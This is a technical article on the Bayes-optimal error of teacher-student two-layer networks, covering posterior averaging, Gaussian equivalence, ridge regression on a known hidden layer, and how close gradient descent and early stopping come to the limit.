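# Bayes-optimal generalisation of two-layer networks with a fixed hidden layer, and how close gradient-based training comes

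## The learning problem and the lowest error any method can reach

A two-layer neural network turns an input vector into a single number. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs and applies a nonlinear function, the activation. A second set of weights, the readout, combines the results into one output. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to the labels of a set of examples. Some error on new examples nearly always remains, and with real data it is usually impossible to tell how much of it a better method could remove.

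The teacher-student setting gets around this by controlling where the data come from. A network with random weights, the teacher, labels random inputs. Another model, the student, uses these labelled examples to predict the labels of new inputs. Because every step that generates the data has a known probability law, one can calculate the lowest average error that any method could reach from the same examples and compare a trained network's error with it. Maillard, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples*, trace the approach to work by Gardner and Derrida in 1989 and by Sompolinsky and co-workers in 1990.

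### The teacher

The teacher produces a label $y$ from an input $x$ by the formula

$$y=\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\;a\cdot\sigma\!\left(\frac{Wx}{\sqrt{d}}\right)+\xi .$$

The input $x$ consists of $d$ independent standard Gaussian numbers. Row $i$ of the $k \times d$ matrix $W$ holds the incoming weights of hidden unit $i$. The entries of $W$ are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance $\Delta_1$. The activation $\sigma$ acts on each of the $k$ hidden units separately; common choices are tanh, the square, and ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. The vector $a$ holds the $k$ readout weights, which are again independent Gaussians, with variance $\Delta_a$. The label noise $\xi$ is a fresh Gaussian number of variance $\Delta$ for every example. The training set $D$ contains $n$ pairs $(x_\mu,y_\mu)$ generated this way. We write $\theta=(a,W)$ for all the weights together, $f_\theta(x)$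 for the output without noise, and $\theta_0$ for the teacher's weights.

The two square roots keep the hidden units' inputs and the network's output at a sensible scale as the network grows. Each hidden unit's input has variance about $\Delta_1$, and the noiseless output has variance $\Delta_a\,\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)^2]$, where $z$ is Gaussian with variance $\Delta_1$. Always predicting zero, which requires no data, gives a mean squared error of $\Delta_a\,\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)^2]+\Delta$, a useful upper reference. With both prior variances at 1, the first term is 0.5 for ReLU and about 0.635 for $\tanh(2z)$.

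This is the one-hidden-layer case of the set-up that Cui, Zdeborová and Krzakala (2023) use for regression in *Optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width*. Other papers use variants. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) sets the second moments of the weights to 1 but also allows non-Gaussian weight distributions, such as hidden weights of plus or minus one. Maillard and colleagues set all readouts to 1, divide by $k$ instead of $\sqrt{k}$, and put the noise inside the hidden units.

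### Why averaging over the posterior is optimal

Before seeing any data, the learner's knowledge of the weights is the prior, here the two Gaussian laws for $a$ and $W$. The likelihood is the probability density of the observed labels for a given choice of weights. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and yields the posterior, the distribution of the weights given the data:

$$P(\theta\mid D)\;\propto\;\exp\left[-\frac{\|a\|^2}{2\Delta_a}-\frac{\|W\|^2}{2\Delta_1}-\frac{1}{2\Delta}\sum_{\mu=1}^{n}\big(y_\mu-f_\theta(x_\mu)\big)^2\right].$$

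Multiplied by $-2\Delta$, the exponent is a common training loss, the sum of squared training errors plus a weight-decay penalty with strength $\Delta/\Delta_a$ on the readout and $\Delta/\Delta_1$ on the hidden weights. Minimising this loss gives the most probable set of weights. The optimal predictor instead averages the outputs $f_\theta(x)$ over all weights in proportion to their posterior probability. Angle brackets, as in $\langle f_\theta(x)\rangle$, denote this average.

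The proof takes a few lines. Let $g$ be the prediction of any method whatever for a new input $x$, and let $m=\mathbb{E}[y\mid x,D]$. Adding and subtracting $m$ inside the square gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-g)^2\mid x,D\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(y-m)^2\mid x,D\big]+(m-g)^2 .$$

The cross term is $2(m-g)\,\mathbb{E}[y-m\mid x,D]$, which is zero by the definition of $m$. The first term on the right does not depend on $g$, so the best choice is $g=m$. Since the noise has mean zero, $m=\langle f_\theta(x)\rangle$. The Bayes-optimal mean squared error is therefore

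$$\varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}}=\mathbb{E}\big(y-\langle f_\theta(x)\rangle\big)^2 ,$$

with the expectation taken over teachers, training sets and test examples. The Bayes limit is the value this approaches as the sizes grow.

The argument holds for any form of $g$ and any amount of computing time, so the bound applies to a kernel method, a much larger network or a transformer. Because the argument does not limit computing time, it does not guarantee that a fast algorithm can attain the bound.

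One has to average the outputs of the networks in the posterior rather than their weights. Swapping two hidden units along with their readouts leaves the function unchanged, so the posterior gives every reordering of a network's hidden units the same probability. The exact average of $W$ over the posterior therefore has identical rows, and a network built from it would be nearly useless.

"Bayes-optimal" also assumes that the learner knows the architecture (including $k$ and $\sigma$), the prior variances $\Delta_a$ and $\Delta_1$, and the noise level $\Delta$. Only the weights and the individual noise values are unknown. Aubin, Maillard and colleagues (2018), in *The committee machine*, point out that in practice nobody knows the teacher's model. The bound still holds for a less informed learner, who can do no better on average. But part of the gap between a trained network and the limit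 may then come from missing information, and a better optimiser would not close that part.

The bound is also an average over teachers, so a method that guesses a particular teacher can beat it on that teacher. This matters little at large sizes, because the error for a single teacher and training set is then close to the average.

### One posterior draw has twice the excess error

Suppose we draw a teacher $\theta_0$ from the prior, generate the data $D$, and then draw a student $\theta_1$ from the posterior. By Bayes' rule, the pair $(\theta_0,D)$ has the same joint distribution as if we had generated $D$ first and then drawn $\theta_0$ from the posterior. Given the data, the teacher and student are therefore independent draws from the same distribution, so we can swap them inside any expectation without changing its value. Physicists call this exchangeability the Nishimori property. It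 fails if the student's posterior uses the wrong priors or noise level.

A simple consequence settles how good a single draw is. Fix $x$ and $D$, and let $V$ be the posterior variance of $f_\theta(x)$. The teacher's noiseless output $f_{\theta_0}(x)$ is itself a draw with mean $\langle f_\theta(x)\rangle$ and variance $V$. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f_{\theta_0}-\langle f_\theta\rangle)^2\mid x,D\big]=V,\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[(f_{\theta_0}-f_{\theta_1})^2\mid x,D\big]=V+V=2V .$$

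Averaging over inputs and training sets preserves the ratio. The Gibbs estimator, which predicts with one random draw from the posterior, therefore has exactly twice the excess error of the posterior mean. Excess error is the error minus the noise variance. If the posterior mean has excess error $V$, averaging $s$ independent draws gives $V+V/s$, or $(s+1)/s$ times the optimum. This is 50% above the optimum for two draws and 10% above it for ten. Aubin and colleagues derive the factor of two for a constant number of hidden units, and Barbier and colleagues use it, together with the formula for $s$ draws, for hidden layers that grow with the input. The derivation does not require large sizes or a particular activation.

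Barbier and colleagues rely on this to save computing time, taking one sample per training set and halving its excess error. To test this shortcut, they ran two independent chains of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampler that uses gradients to move through the space of weights, on a ReLU network with $d=150$ and $k=75$. After long enough runs, the two chains' predictions differed from each other as much as one chain's differed from the teacher's, as exchangeability requires. The two differences were also equal for chains stuck in a state with higher than optimal error, so passing the test justifies the halving but does not show that the sampler has found the best part of the posterior.

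### Error with and without label noise

The noise on a test label is independent of the student's training data, so the error on noisy labels is the excess error plus $\Delta$. A single draw from the posterior has twice the excess error of the posterior mean, but less than twice the total error. If $\Delta=0.1$ and the Bayes-optimal excess is 0.05, the total error is 0.15 for the posterior mean and 0.20 for a single draw, a ratio of 1.33. Conventions differ, so anyone comparing a trained network with a published curve needs to know whether the curve shows excess or total error.

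| Source | Error reported | To obtain the excess error |
|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Mean squared error on noisy labels | Subtract $\Delta$ |
| Barbier and colleagues | The same, with $\Delta$ already removed | Use as it stands |
| Aubin and colleagues | Half the mean squared difference from the teacher's output | Multiply by 2 |
| Maillard and colleagues | Mean squared error on noisy labels times $k/2$, minus $\Delta(2+\Delta)$ | Multiply by $2/k$ |

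In the last row, the teacher of Maillard and colleagues outputs the mean of $k$ squares, which varies less as $k$ grows, so the raw error shrinks with the width. The factor $k/2$ compensates for this, so that the rescaled error is 1 with no data and 0 once the learner knows the teacher. Noise inside the hidden units contributes the term $\Delta(2+\Delta)$ on this scale. For a network that divides by $\sqrt{k}$ instead of $k$, the conversion factor is 2.

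### Three meanings of a fixed hidden layer

The phrase "fixed hidden layer" can mean that the learner knows the hidden weights, and the question is how much data it needs to learn the readout. The learner can then compute the $k$ features $\sigma(Wx/\sqrt d)$, and the label depends linearly on the unknown readout, so the task is linear regression. The standard method, ridge regression, chooses the readout $a$ that minimises the sum of squared training errors plus a constant $\lambda$ times $\|a\|^2$. The penalty keeps the readout weights small when data are scarce or noisy. *Deterministic equivalent and error universality of deep random features learning* (2023) gives a formula for the test error of ridge regression when student and teacher share the same frozen layers.

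A random-features student also has a frozen hidden layer and a trained readout, but its hidden weights are independent of the teacher's, so its features differ from the teacher's. It is a restricted method for a harder problem, where the teacher's hidden weights are fixed but unknown to the learner.

In that harder problem, "fixed" means only that the teacher stays the same from one example to the next. The learner has to infer both $a$ and $W$, and the limit measures how much of an entire random network any method can learn from $n$ examples. For the same $n$, this limit is at least as high as the limit with known hidden weights, because extra information cannot raise the optimal error. Cui and colleagues, Barbier and colleagues, and Maillard and colleagues all study this version.

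Some of this work fixes the readout layer instead of the hidden layer. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025) gives the student the teacher's readout weights and has it learn the hidden ones. This changes how training proceeds, but it doesn't change the lowest achievable error when there is enough data to learn about the hidden weights. Barbier and colleagues show that the error is unaffected because the data can reveal at most an amount of information of order $k$ about the $k$ readouts, which is negligible when $n$ is of order $d^2$ and $k$ is of order $d$.

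In the third meaning, the number of hidden units, $k$, is fixed (at two or five, say) while $d$ goes to infinity. The hidden weights are still unknown, but the teacher now depends on its input only through $k$ weighted sums. Aubin and colleagues use this limit to determine when a learner can tell a few hidden units apart and whether an efficient algorithm can do so too. *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting* (2025) covers the intermediate case, where $k$ is large but much smaller than $d$, and works out the regularisation a student needs to approach the Bayes-optimal error.

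### How many samples count as many

The number of unknowns indicates how much data each version needs. The teacher has $kd$ hidden weights and $k$ readouts. When the hidden layer grows in proportion to the input, so that $k=\gamma d$, there are $\gamma d^2$ hidden weights but only $\gamma d$ readouts.

In the linear sample regime, $n=\alpha d$, the number of samples scales with the number of readouts, so this regime is natural when the learner knows the hidden weights. It also suits a constant number of hidden units $k$, since the number of hidden weights, $kd$, is then proportional to $d$. It provides very little data for learning an unknown hidden layer of width $k=\gamma d$, because the number of samples per hidden weight is $\alpha/(\gamma d)$, which goes to zero as $d$ grows. The quadratic sample regime, $n=\alpha_2 d^2$, gives $\alpha_2/\gamma$ samples per hidden weight, which stays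 constant as the network grows.

If $d=200$ and $k=100$, then $\gamma=0.5$ and the teacher has 20,000 hidden weights and 100 readout weights. With $\alpha=2$, the student has 400 training examples, which is four per readout weight but only one per 50 hidden weights. With $\alpha_2=2$, it has 80,000 examples, or four per hidden weight.

Counting parameters is only a guide, because it treats all hidden units as equally important. *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (Nguyen, 2026) studies teachers whose features fall off in strength as a power law. The student can then learn only some of these features from a given amount of data, and the number it can learn, the "effective width", matters more than $k$ itself.

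Computing the limit directly requires sampling from a distribution over roughly $d^2$ weights, which is slow and sometimes fails. Most of the formulas come from the replica method, a technique from statistical physics. It computes the average of $Z^p$, where $Z$ is the posterior's normalising constant, for whole numbers $p$, as if $p$ copies of the student shared one training set. Extrapolating to $p\to0$ then gives the average of $\log Z$, from which the error follows. This extrapolation is not rigorous. Aubin and colleagues proved the resulting formula for a constant number of hidden units under one technical assumption, but Cui and colleagues present their formula for proportional width as a conjecture.

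### What gradient descent does instead

Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeatedly moves them in the direction that lowers the training error. The prior enters only through the starting weights and any weight decay the user adds. When the error stops falling, the method predicts with the one set of weights it has reached, without averaging over others. Barbier and colleagues therefore do not halve the error they report for Adam, a widely used variant that adapts the step size for each weight.

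The excess error of a single trained network can therefore be compared with two reference values, the Bayes-optimal excess error and twice that. A network drawn from the posterior would achieve the doubled value, but no theorem shows that gradient descent produces such a draw. This is at least plausible without label noise, because the posterior is then the prior restricted to weights that reproduce every training label exactly, and gradient descent that reaches zero training error also finds weights in that set. Experiments are needed to test whether it finds them with the posterior's probabilities. For the quadratic activation, Maillard and colleagues found that single runs had about twice the optimal error.

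With label noise, a network trained to zero training error no longer resembles a posterior draw, because it also fits the noise. The Nishimori property implies that a posterior draw has, on average, the same mean squared error on the training labels as the teacher, which is $\Delta$.

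## Computing the limit when the hidden layer is known and only the readout is learned

When the learner knows the teacher's hidden weights $W$, learning the readout is linear regression. The optimal predictor and its error have explicit formulas, and gradient descent provably reaches this error with the right weight decay.

### The posterior mean is ridge regression

Let $\phi(x)=\sigma(Wx/\sqrt d)$ be the vector of hidden-unit outputs, or features, for the input $x$. Stack the features of the training inputs into an $n\times k$ matrix $\Phi$. The labels are then $y=\Phi a/\sqrt k+\xi$. With $W$ fixed at its true value, the exponent of the posterior is quadratic in $a$, so the posterior is Gaussian with covariance $C$ and mean $\hat a$:

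$$C=\Big(\frac{I}{\Delta_a}+\frac{\Phi^\top\Phi}{k\Delta}\Big)^{-1},\qquad \hat a=\frac{1}{\sqrt k\,\Delta}\,C\,\Phi^\top y .$$

A Gaussian's mean is also its peak, so $\hat a$ minimises

$$\sum_{\mu=1}^n\Big(y_\mu-\frac{a\cdot\phi(x_\mu)}{\sqrt k}\Big)^2+\frac{\Delta}{\Delta_a}\|a\|^2 .$$

This is ridge regression with penalty $\lambda=\Delta/\Delta_a$, where the loss is the sum of squared errors and the features are divided by $\sqrt k$. Software packages use different normalisations, which change the penalty. If the loss is the mean of the squared errors, the penalty is $\Delta/(n\Delta_a)$. If the loss is the sum but the features are not divided by $\sqrt k$, the penalty is $k\Delta/\Delta_a$.

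Because the known $W$ identifies each hidden unit and the output is linear in $a$, a single network with the averaged readout $\hat a$ outputs exactly the posterior average. When the hidden layer is unknown, averaging the weights ruins the predictor.

The posterior variance of the noiseless output at a new input $x$ is $\phi(x)^\top C\,\phi(x)/k$. Its average over inputs is the optimal excess error, $\mathrm{tr}(\Omega C)/k$, where $\Omega=\mathbb{E}[\phi(x)\phi(x)^\top]$. Since $C$ depends on the training inputs but not on their labels, one can compute this error without them. For a few thousand hidden units, a computer can evaluate the trace directly to check the large-size formula below.

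### Gaussian equivalence

The large-size formula requires the eigenvalues of $\Omega$. Two numbers describe how the activation affects them. With $z$ Gaussian of variance $\Delta_1$, and for an activation with $\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)]=0$,

$$\kappa_1=\frac{\mathbb{E}[z\,\sigma(z)]}{\Delta_1},\qquad \kappa_\star^2=\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)^2]-\Delta_1\kappa_1^2 .$$

Here $\kappa_1$ is the slope of the best linear fit to $\sigma$, and $\kappa_\star^2$ is the variance that this fit leaves unexplained. For $\tanh(2z)$ with $\Delta_1=1$, $\kappa_1\approx0.729$ and $\kappa_\star\approx0.321$.

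Gaussian equivalence replaces the features by a linear map plus independent noise:

$$\phi(x)\;\to\;\kappa_1\frac{Wx}{\sqrt d}+\kappa_\star z',\qquad z'\sim\mathcal N(0,I_k),$$

which gives the covariance

$$\Omega=\kappa_1^2\,\frac{WW^\top}{d}+\kappa_\star^2 I .$$

This follows from expanding the covariance of two hidden units' outputs in powers of the correlation between their inputs. For two different units, that correlation is only of order $1/\sqrt d$ because the rows of $W$ are random. The linear term is $\kappa_1^2$ times the covariance of the inputs. For an odd activation the next term is cubic, of order $d^{-3/2}$, too small to change the eigenvalues even when summed over all $k$ units. The nonlinear part therefore contributes only on the diagonal, where it adds $\kappa_\star^2$.

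The eigenvalues of $WW^\top/d$ follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result on large random matrices. The nonzero eigenvalues lie between $\Delta_1(1-\sqrt\gamma)^2$ and $\Delta_1(1+\sqrt\gamma)^2$. If $\gamma>1$, a fraction $1-1/\gamma$ of the eigenvalues are zero.

If the activation has a nonzero mean $\kappa_0=\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)]$, as ReLU does, the formula for $\kappa_\star^2$ also subtracts $\kappa_0^2$. For ReLU, $\kappa_1=0.5$ and $\kappa_\star\approx0.301$. The mean adds one very large eigenvalue, about $k\kappa_0^2$, to $\Omega$. Any number of samples proportional to $d$ is enough to learn the corresponding direction almost perfectly, so it matters only when there are no data.

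### What has been proved about the equivalence

Hu and Lu (2020) proved in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features* that the nonlinear features and their Gaussian replacement give the same training and test errors when $n$, $d$ and $k$ grow in proportion. Their proof replaces the nonlinear feature vectors with Gaussian ones one training example at a time and bounds the total change. It assumes Gaussian hidden weights, a smooth convex loss, a strongly convex penalty, and an odd activation with three bounded derivatives. ReLU does not meet these conditions, but in their simulations with $d=200$ and $n=600$, the errors for ReLU features were already very close to the Gaussian prediction.

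The labels in that theorem depend on a single weighted sum of the inputs, whereas here they come from the hidden layer itself. *Deterministic equivalent and error universality of deep random features learning* proves the equivalence for ridge regression when teacher and student share the hidden layer, provided the activation has mean zero and a bounded slope. The proof needs more than the eigenvalues of $\Phi^\top\Phi$, because $\mathrm{tr}(\Omega C)$ also depends on how the eigenvectors of $C$ align with those of $\Omega$.

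Researchers had used the equivalence for years before these proofs. *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (2022) traces it to a 2010 result by El Karoui on kernel matrices. It also cites a later theorem by Montanari and Saeed that extends the equivalence from the minimiser of a loss to the normalising constant of a posterior-like distribution over weights.

The equivalence can fail in other settings. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where the number of features and the number of samples both grow like $d^2$. For labels that depend on a single direction of the input, the Gaussian prediction is wrong if either the training loss or the test loss is not squared error. The fitted output then keeps a visibly non-Gaussian component along that direction. Wen and colleagues correct the theory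 by treating that direction separately and replacing only the rest with Gaussians.

Training the hidden layer can also break the equivalence. *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step* (Cui, Pesce and colleagues, 2024) finds that a single gradient step on $W$, with a learning rate proportional to $d$, already requires a similar correction. Neither problem arises for a random, frozen $W$, squared error and $n$ proportional to $d$, but the formula for $\Omega$ is unreliable for hidden weights taken from a trained network.

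### An equation for the limit

Let $\varepsilon$ be the Bayes-optimal error including label noise, so that $\varepsilon=\Delta+\mathrm{tr}(\Omega C)/k$. The definition of $C$ implies

$$\frac{C}{\Delta_a}+\frac{1}{k\Delta}\sum_{\mu=1}^n\phi_\mu\phi_\mu^\top C=I,$$

where $\phi_\mu=\phi(x_\mu)$. Each $\phi_\mu$ appears both explicitly and inside $C$. To separate the two, let $C_{-\mu}$ be the posterior covariance without example $\mu$. The Sherman–Morrison formula for adding one example gives

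$$\phi_\mu^\top C=\frac{\phi_\mu^\top C_{-\mu}}{1+\phi_\mu^\top C_{-\mu}\phi_\mu/(k\Delta)} .$$

For the covariance $C_{-\mu}$, example $\mu$ is a fresh input. So $\phi_\mu^\top C_{-\mu}\phi_\mu/k$ is the posterior variance at a new point, which at large sizes is close to its average, $\varepsilon-\Delta$. This makes the denominator $\varepsilon/\Delta$. Replacing $\phi_\mu\phi_\mu^\top$ by its mean $\Omega$, and $C_{-\mu}$ by the nearly identical $C$, gives

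$$C\approx\Big(\frac{I}{\Delta_a}+\frac{n}{k\,\varepsilon}\,\Omega\Big)^{-1}.$$

This has the form of the original covariance, with $\Phi^\top\Phi$ replaced by $n\Omega$ and the noise $\Delta$ by the larger value $\varepsilon$. Inserting it into the definition of $\varepsilon$ yields

$$\varepsilon=\Delta+\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k\frac{w_i\,\Delta_a\,\varepsilon}{\varepsilon+(n/k)\,\Delta_a w_i},$$

where $w_1,\dots,w_k$ are the eigenvalues of $\Omega$. To solve this, start from the no-data error $\Delta+\Delta_a\,\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)^2]$ and evaluate the right-hand side repeatedly. The values fall steadily to the only positive solution.

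The equation agrees with an earlier result for ridge regression. Dobriban and Wager (2015), in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*, proved that the error with the best penalty, measured in units of the noise variance, tends to $1/(\ell\,v(-\ell))$ with $\ell=k\Delta/(n\Delta_a)$. Here $v$ is a transform of the eigenvalues of the sample covariance. At $-\ell$ it satisfies

$$\frac1v=\ell+\frac1n\sum_i\frac{w_i}{1+w_iv}.$$

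Substituting $v=n\Delta_a/(k\varepsilon)$ turns this into the equation for $\varepsilon$. Their theorem assumes features that are linear combinations of independent variables, and Gaussian equivalence justifies applying it to nonlinear features.

The literature on Bayesian random-features regression contains the same error formula before the large-size limit. Baek, Berchuck and Mukherjee (2023), in *Asymptotics of Bayesian Uncertainty Estimation in Random Features Regression*, obtain a Gaussian posterior centred on the ridge solution. In the present notation, and with the true noise variance, their predictive variance at an input $x$ is

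$$\Delta\Big[1+\phi(x)^\top\big(\Phi^\top\Phi+k\lambda I\big)^{-1}\phi(x)\Big].$$

Its average over $x$ is $\Delta+\mathrm{tr}(\Omega C)/k$, the starting point of the derivation above.

One can also ask how well the learner recovers the readout weights themselves. Let $q$ be the mean squared error per readout weight, divided by its prior variance $\Delta_a$. A relation that Dobriban and Wager derive becomes

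$$q=1-\frac nk\Big(1-\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}\Big).$$

The eigenvalues of $\Omega$ enter only through $\varepsilon$.

### No data, unlimited data and no noise

When $n=0$, the equation reduces to $\varepsilon=\Delta+\Delta_a\,\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)^2]$, the error of always predicting zero. When $n$ is much larger than $k$, each term of the sum approaches $\varepsilon k/n$, so the excess error is about $\Delta k/n$, which doesn't depend on the activation or the prior variances.

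Without label noise, each sample gives one exact linear equation for the $k$ unknown readout weights. Once $n=k$, the learner can solve for them, provided the features are linearly independent. The equation for $\varepsilon$ reproduces this. For $\Delta=0$ and $n<k$, the positive solution satisfies

$$\frac1k\sum_i\frac{\Delta_a w_i}{\varepsilon+(n/k)\Delta_a w_i}=1,$$

and it reaches zero exactly at $n=k$. Until then $q=1-n/k$, so the unlearned share of the readout falls in a straight line. A purely linear activation with $k>d$ is an exception. Its features span only $d$ dimensions, so $n=d$ samples are enough to predict perfectly, even though they leave some combinations of readout weights undetermined.

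A little noise has a large effect near $n=k$. There the equation becomes

$$\Delta=\frac1k\sum_i\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\varepsilon+\Delta_a w_i},$$

so for small noise $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $\sqrt\Delta$. With $\tanh(2z)$, $\gamma=0.5$ and prior variances of 1, a noise variance of 0.001 gives an error of about 0.0215, more than twenty times the noise. With $n$ well above $k$, the error would be proportional to $\Delta$ itself.

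### A noisy example

For the same network with $\Delta=0.1$, the eigenvalues of $\Omega$ range from about 0.15 to 1.65. Because the Marchenko–Pastur law has a closed-form transform, the sum over eigenvalues reduces to an explicit function of $\varepsilon$, and a few steps of root-finding solve the equation. The last column of the table is for gradient descent started from zero and run to convergence without weight decay.

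| $n/k$ | Bayes limit, with noise | Bayes limit, excess | Unlearned share of readout, $q$ | Descent without weight decay, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.735 | 0.635 | 1 | 0.735 |
| 0.5 | 0.439 | 0.339 | 0.61 | 0.483 |
| 1 | 0.279 | 0.179 | 0.36 | diverges |
| 1.1 | 0.260 | 0.160 | 0.32 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.173 | 0.073 | 0.16 | 0.200 |
| 4 | 0.130 | 0.030 | 0.07 | 0.133 |
| 10 | 0.111 | 0.011 | 0.02 | 0.111 |

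A quick estimate is possible without the eigenvalues. Replacing every $w_i$ by the average $\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)^2]$ turns the equation into a quadratic. With $s=\Delta_a\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)^2]$, the solution is

$$\varepsilon=\tfrac12\Big[\Delta+\big(1-\tfrac nk\big)s+\sqrt{\big(\Delta-(1-\tfrac nk)s\big)^2+4\Delta s}\Big].$$

Each term of the sum is a concave function of $w_i$, so this estimate is never below the true limit. In the example it gives 0.307 at $n=k$, which is 10% too high, and 0.131 at $n=4k$, where the limit is 0.130.

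These limits assume that the learner knows $W$. Cui and colleagues found that a learner who doesn't know $W$ can learn only the linear part of the teacher from a number of samples proportional to $d$, so the error stays well above $\Delta$ however large $\alpha$ is.

### Gradient descent on the readout

The ridge loss is convex and has a single minimum, so gradient descent with weight decay $\Delta/\Delta_a$, in the normalisation above, reaches $\hat a$ from any starting point, and the trained network attains the Bayes limit. The factor of two does not appear here because descent ends at the posterior mean rather than at a random draw from the posterior. In the example with $n=k$, the curvature of the loss varies by a factor of at most about 67 between directions, so several hundred steps are enough. An optimiser that applies weight decay outside the gradient, as AdamW does, minimises a slightly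 different objective and may not end at $\hat a$.

Choosing the right penalty matters most when $n$ is close to $k$. In the example, a penalty ten times too small raises the error at $n=k$ from 0.279 to 0.432, and one ten times too large raises it to 0.409.

Without weight decay and with more samples than hidden units, gradient descent converges to ordinary least squares. Its error including noise tends to $\Delta/(1-k/n)$, whatever the eigenvalues of $\Omega$. This error diverges as $n$ approaches $k$, because some directions in feature space then have almost no variance in the training set, and tiny label noise produces huge readout weights. At $n=1.1k$ the error in the table is 1.10, which is worse than using no data. *Implicit Regularization of Random Feature Models* (Jacot, Simsek and colleagues, 2020) shows the same divergence for random features at $n=k$, and shows that a modest ridge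 penalty suppresses it.

With fewer samples than hidden units, many readouts fit the training labels exactly, and the one gradient descent finds depends on the starting point. Gradient updates change $a$ only within the span of the training features, so any component outside that span keeps its initial value. Starting from zero therefore gives the solution with the smallest norm. If there is no label noise, this solution is the posterior mean, so gradient descent is optimal without weight decay.

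If the initial readout is drawn at random from the prior and the data are noiseless, the data determine the component inside the span, and the component outside it keeps its prior distribution. The readout trained by gradient descent is then provably an exact draw from the posterior, with twice the optimal excess error. A smaller initialisation would provably do better. For the example network at $n=0.5k$ and $\Delta=0$, the error is 0.264 from a zero start and 0.528 from a start drawn from the prior.

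### Early stopping instead of weight decay

Stopping gradient descent before it converges has much the same effect as a ridge penalty. In a direction of feature space where the training set has variance $s$, ridge regression with penalty $\lambda$ keeps a fraction $s/(s+\lambda)$ of the least-squares fit. Gradient descent from zero with very small steps keeps a fraction $1-e^{-ts}$, where $t$ is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Both methods fit the high-variance directions almost fully and suppress the low-variance ones, where noise distorts the least-squares fit most.

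*A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) quantifies this resemblance with bounds on the excess error. The solution stopped at time $t=1/\lambda$ has at most 1.6862 times the excess error of ridge regression with penalty $\lambda$. When the stopping time and the penalty are both optimal, the ratio is between 1 and 1.2147. The lower bound holds because the best ridge penalty gives the Bayes-optimal predictor, which no stopping time can beat. The bounds hold for any feature matrix, so they apply to the hidden features without Gaussian equivalence.

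In practice the gap seems to be much smaller than the bound allows. In a simulation by Ali and colleagues with 500 samples and 1,000 features, the best stopped error was only 1.0036 times the best ridge error. For the example network at $n=k$, the bound guarantees an error of at most 0.317 including noise, against a limit of 0.279. With a ratio like the one in the simulation, the error would be almost equal to the limit.

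The proof of the 1.2147 bound uses the stopping time $t=n\Delta_a/\Delta$, for a loss equal to half the mean squared error and features divided by $\sqrt k$. A practitioner who does not know the variances would choose the stopping time on held-out data, which often takes less computation than refitting with many penalties.

*On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) shows that early stopping lowers the expected error if the ridge penalty is below its optimal value, but not otherwise. In a test with 40 samples and 100 parameters, stopping early with too weak a penalty gave about the same error as running to convergence with the optimal penalty.

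### Readout weights that are not Gaussian

Ridge regression is the exact posterior mean only for a Gaussian prior on the readout. For any other prior, the posterior mean is a nonlinear function of the labels and has a lower error. The error of ridge regression does not change because, as Ali and colleagues note, it depends only on the first two moments of the prior and the noise. The solution $\varepsilon$ of the equation therefore still gives the ridge error for any readout distribution with mean zero, independent entries and variance $\Delta_a$. For non-Gaussian priors, $\varepsilon$ is an upper bound on the Bayes limit, so the Gaussian is the hardest to learn among readout priors with a given variance.

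A trained readout can be far from the Bayes limit even when its loss is convex and the optimiser has found the exact minimum. Suppose every readout weight is $+1$ or $-1$, the activation is tanh and there is no noise. Two different sign patterns almost never produce the same output on a random input, so at finite sizes a single exact label identifies the whole readout in principle. The learner would need extremely precise labels, and a brute-force search would have to check up to $2^k$ patterns. Ridge regression does not use the restriction to signs and needs $k$ samples.

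### Uncertainty estimates

The posterior also gives an error estimate for each prediction, $\Delta+\phi(x)^\top C\,\phi(x)/k$. When the learner has the right hidden layer, prior and noise level, the average of this estimate over inputs equals the true expected error. The learner can also estimate the noise level from the training data. Baek and colleagues use $y\cdot(y-\hat y)/n$, where $\hat y$ is the vector of fitted training outputs. With the correct model and penalty, the expected value of this estimate is exactly $\Delta$, because the labels have covariance $\Delta_a(\Phi\Phi^\top/k+\lambda I)$ and the residual is $\lambda(\Phi\Phi^\top/k+\lambda I)^{-1}y$, so the matrix and its inverse cancel in the expectation.

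Baek and colleagues study a misspecified model, where the target is a linear function plus a random nonlinear one and the learner regresses on random features that cannot represent the target exactly. As the penalty goes to zero at $n=k$, the true error diverges, but the large-size formula for the predicted variance stays finite, so a user relying on the Bayesian error bars would get no warning in the region where the predictor is worst.

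In very wide networks, the predicted variance can instead exceed the true error, even after removing the noise from the variance. This happens when the linear part of the target is strong compared with the nonlinear part and the noise together, which makes the best penalty zero. With a weaker signal, the best penalty is positive, and at that penalty the two agree. They also agree when there are far more samples than features, though in the simulations this took more data than many applications have.

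Wenzel and colleagues observed that Bayesian neural networks often predict better with an artificially sharpened posterior, which is known as the "cold posterior" effect. Baek and colleagues suggest that overly wide posteriors might help explain this effect, but their model cannot test the idea because sharpening its Gaussian posterior leaves the mean prediction unchanged.

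## Computing the limit when the hidden layer is unknown and samples grow in proportion to input dimension

A learner who does not know the hidden weights must infer roughly $\gamma d^2$ of them from only $\alpha d$ labels. Cui and colleagues found that the Bayes limit is then the positive root of a quadratic equation. The best predictor is a linear function of the input, and the nonlinear part of the teacher raises the error exactly as extra label noise would. They derived this with the replica method and two conjectures about the posterior. Later work proved the result for smooth, odd activations.

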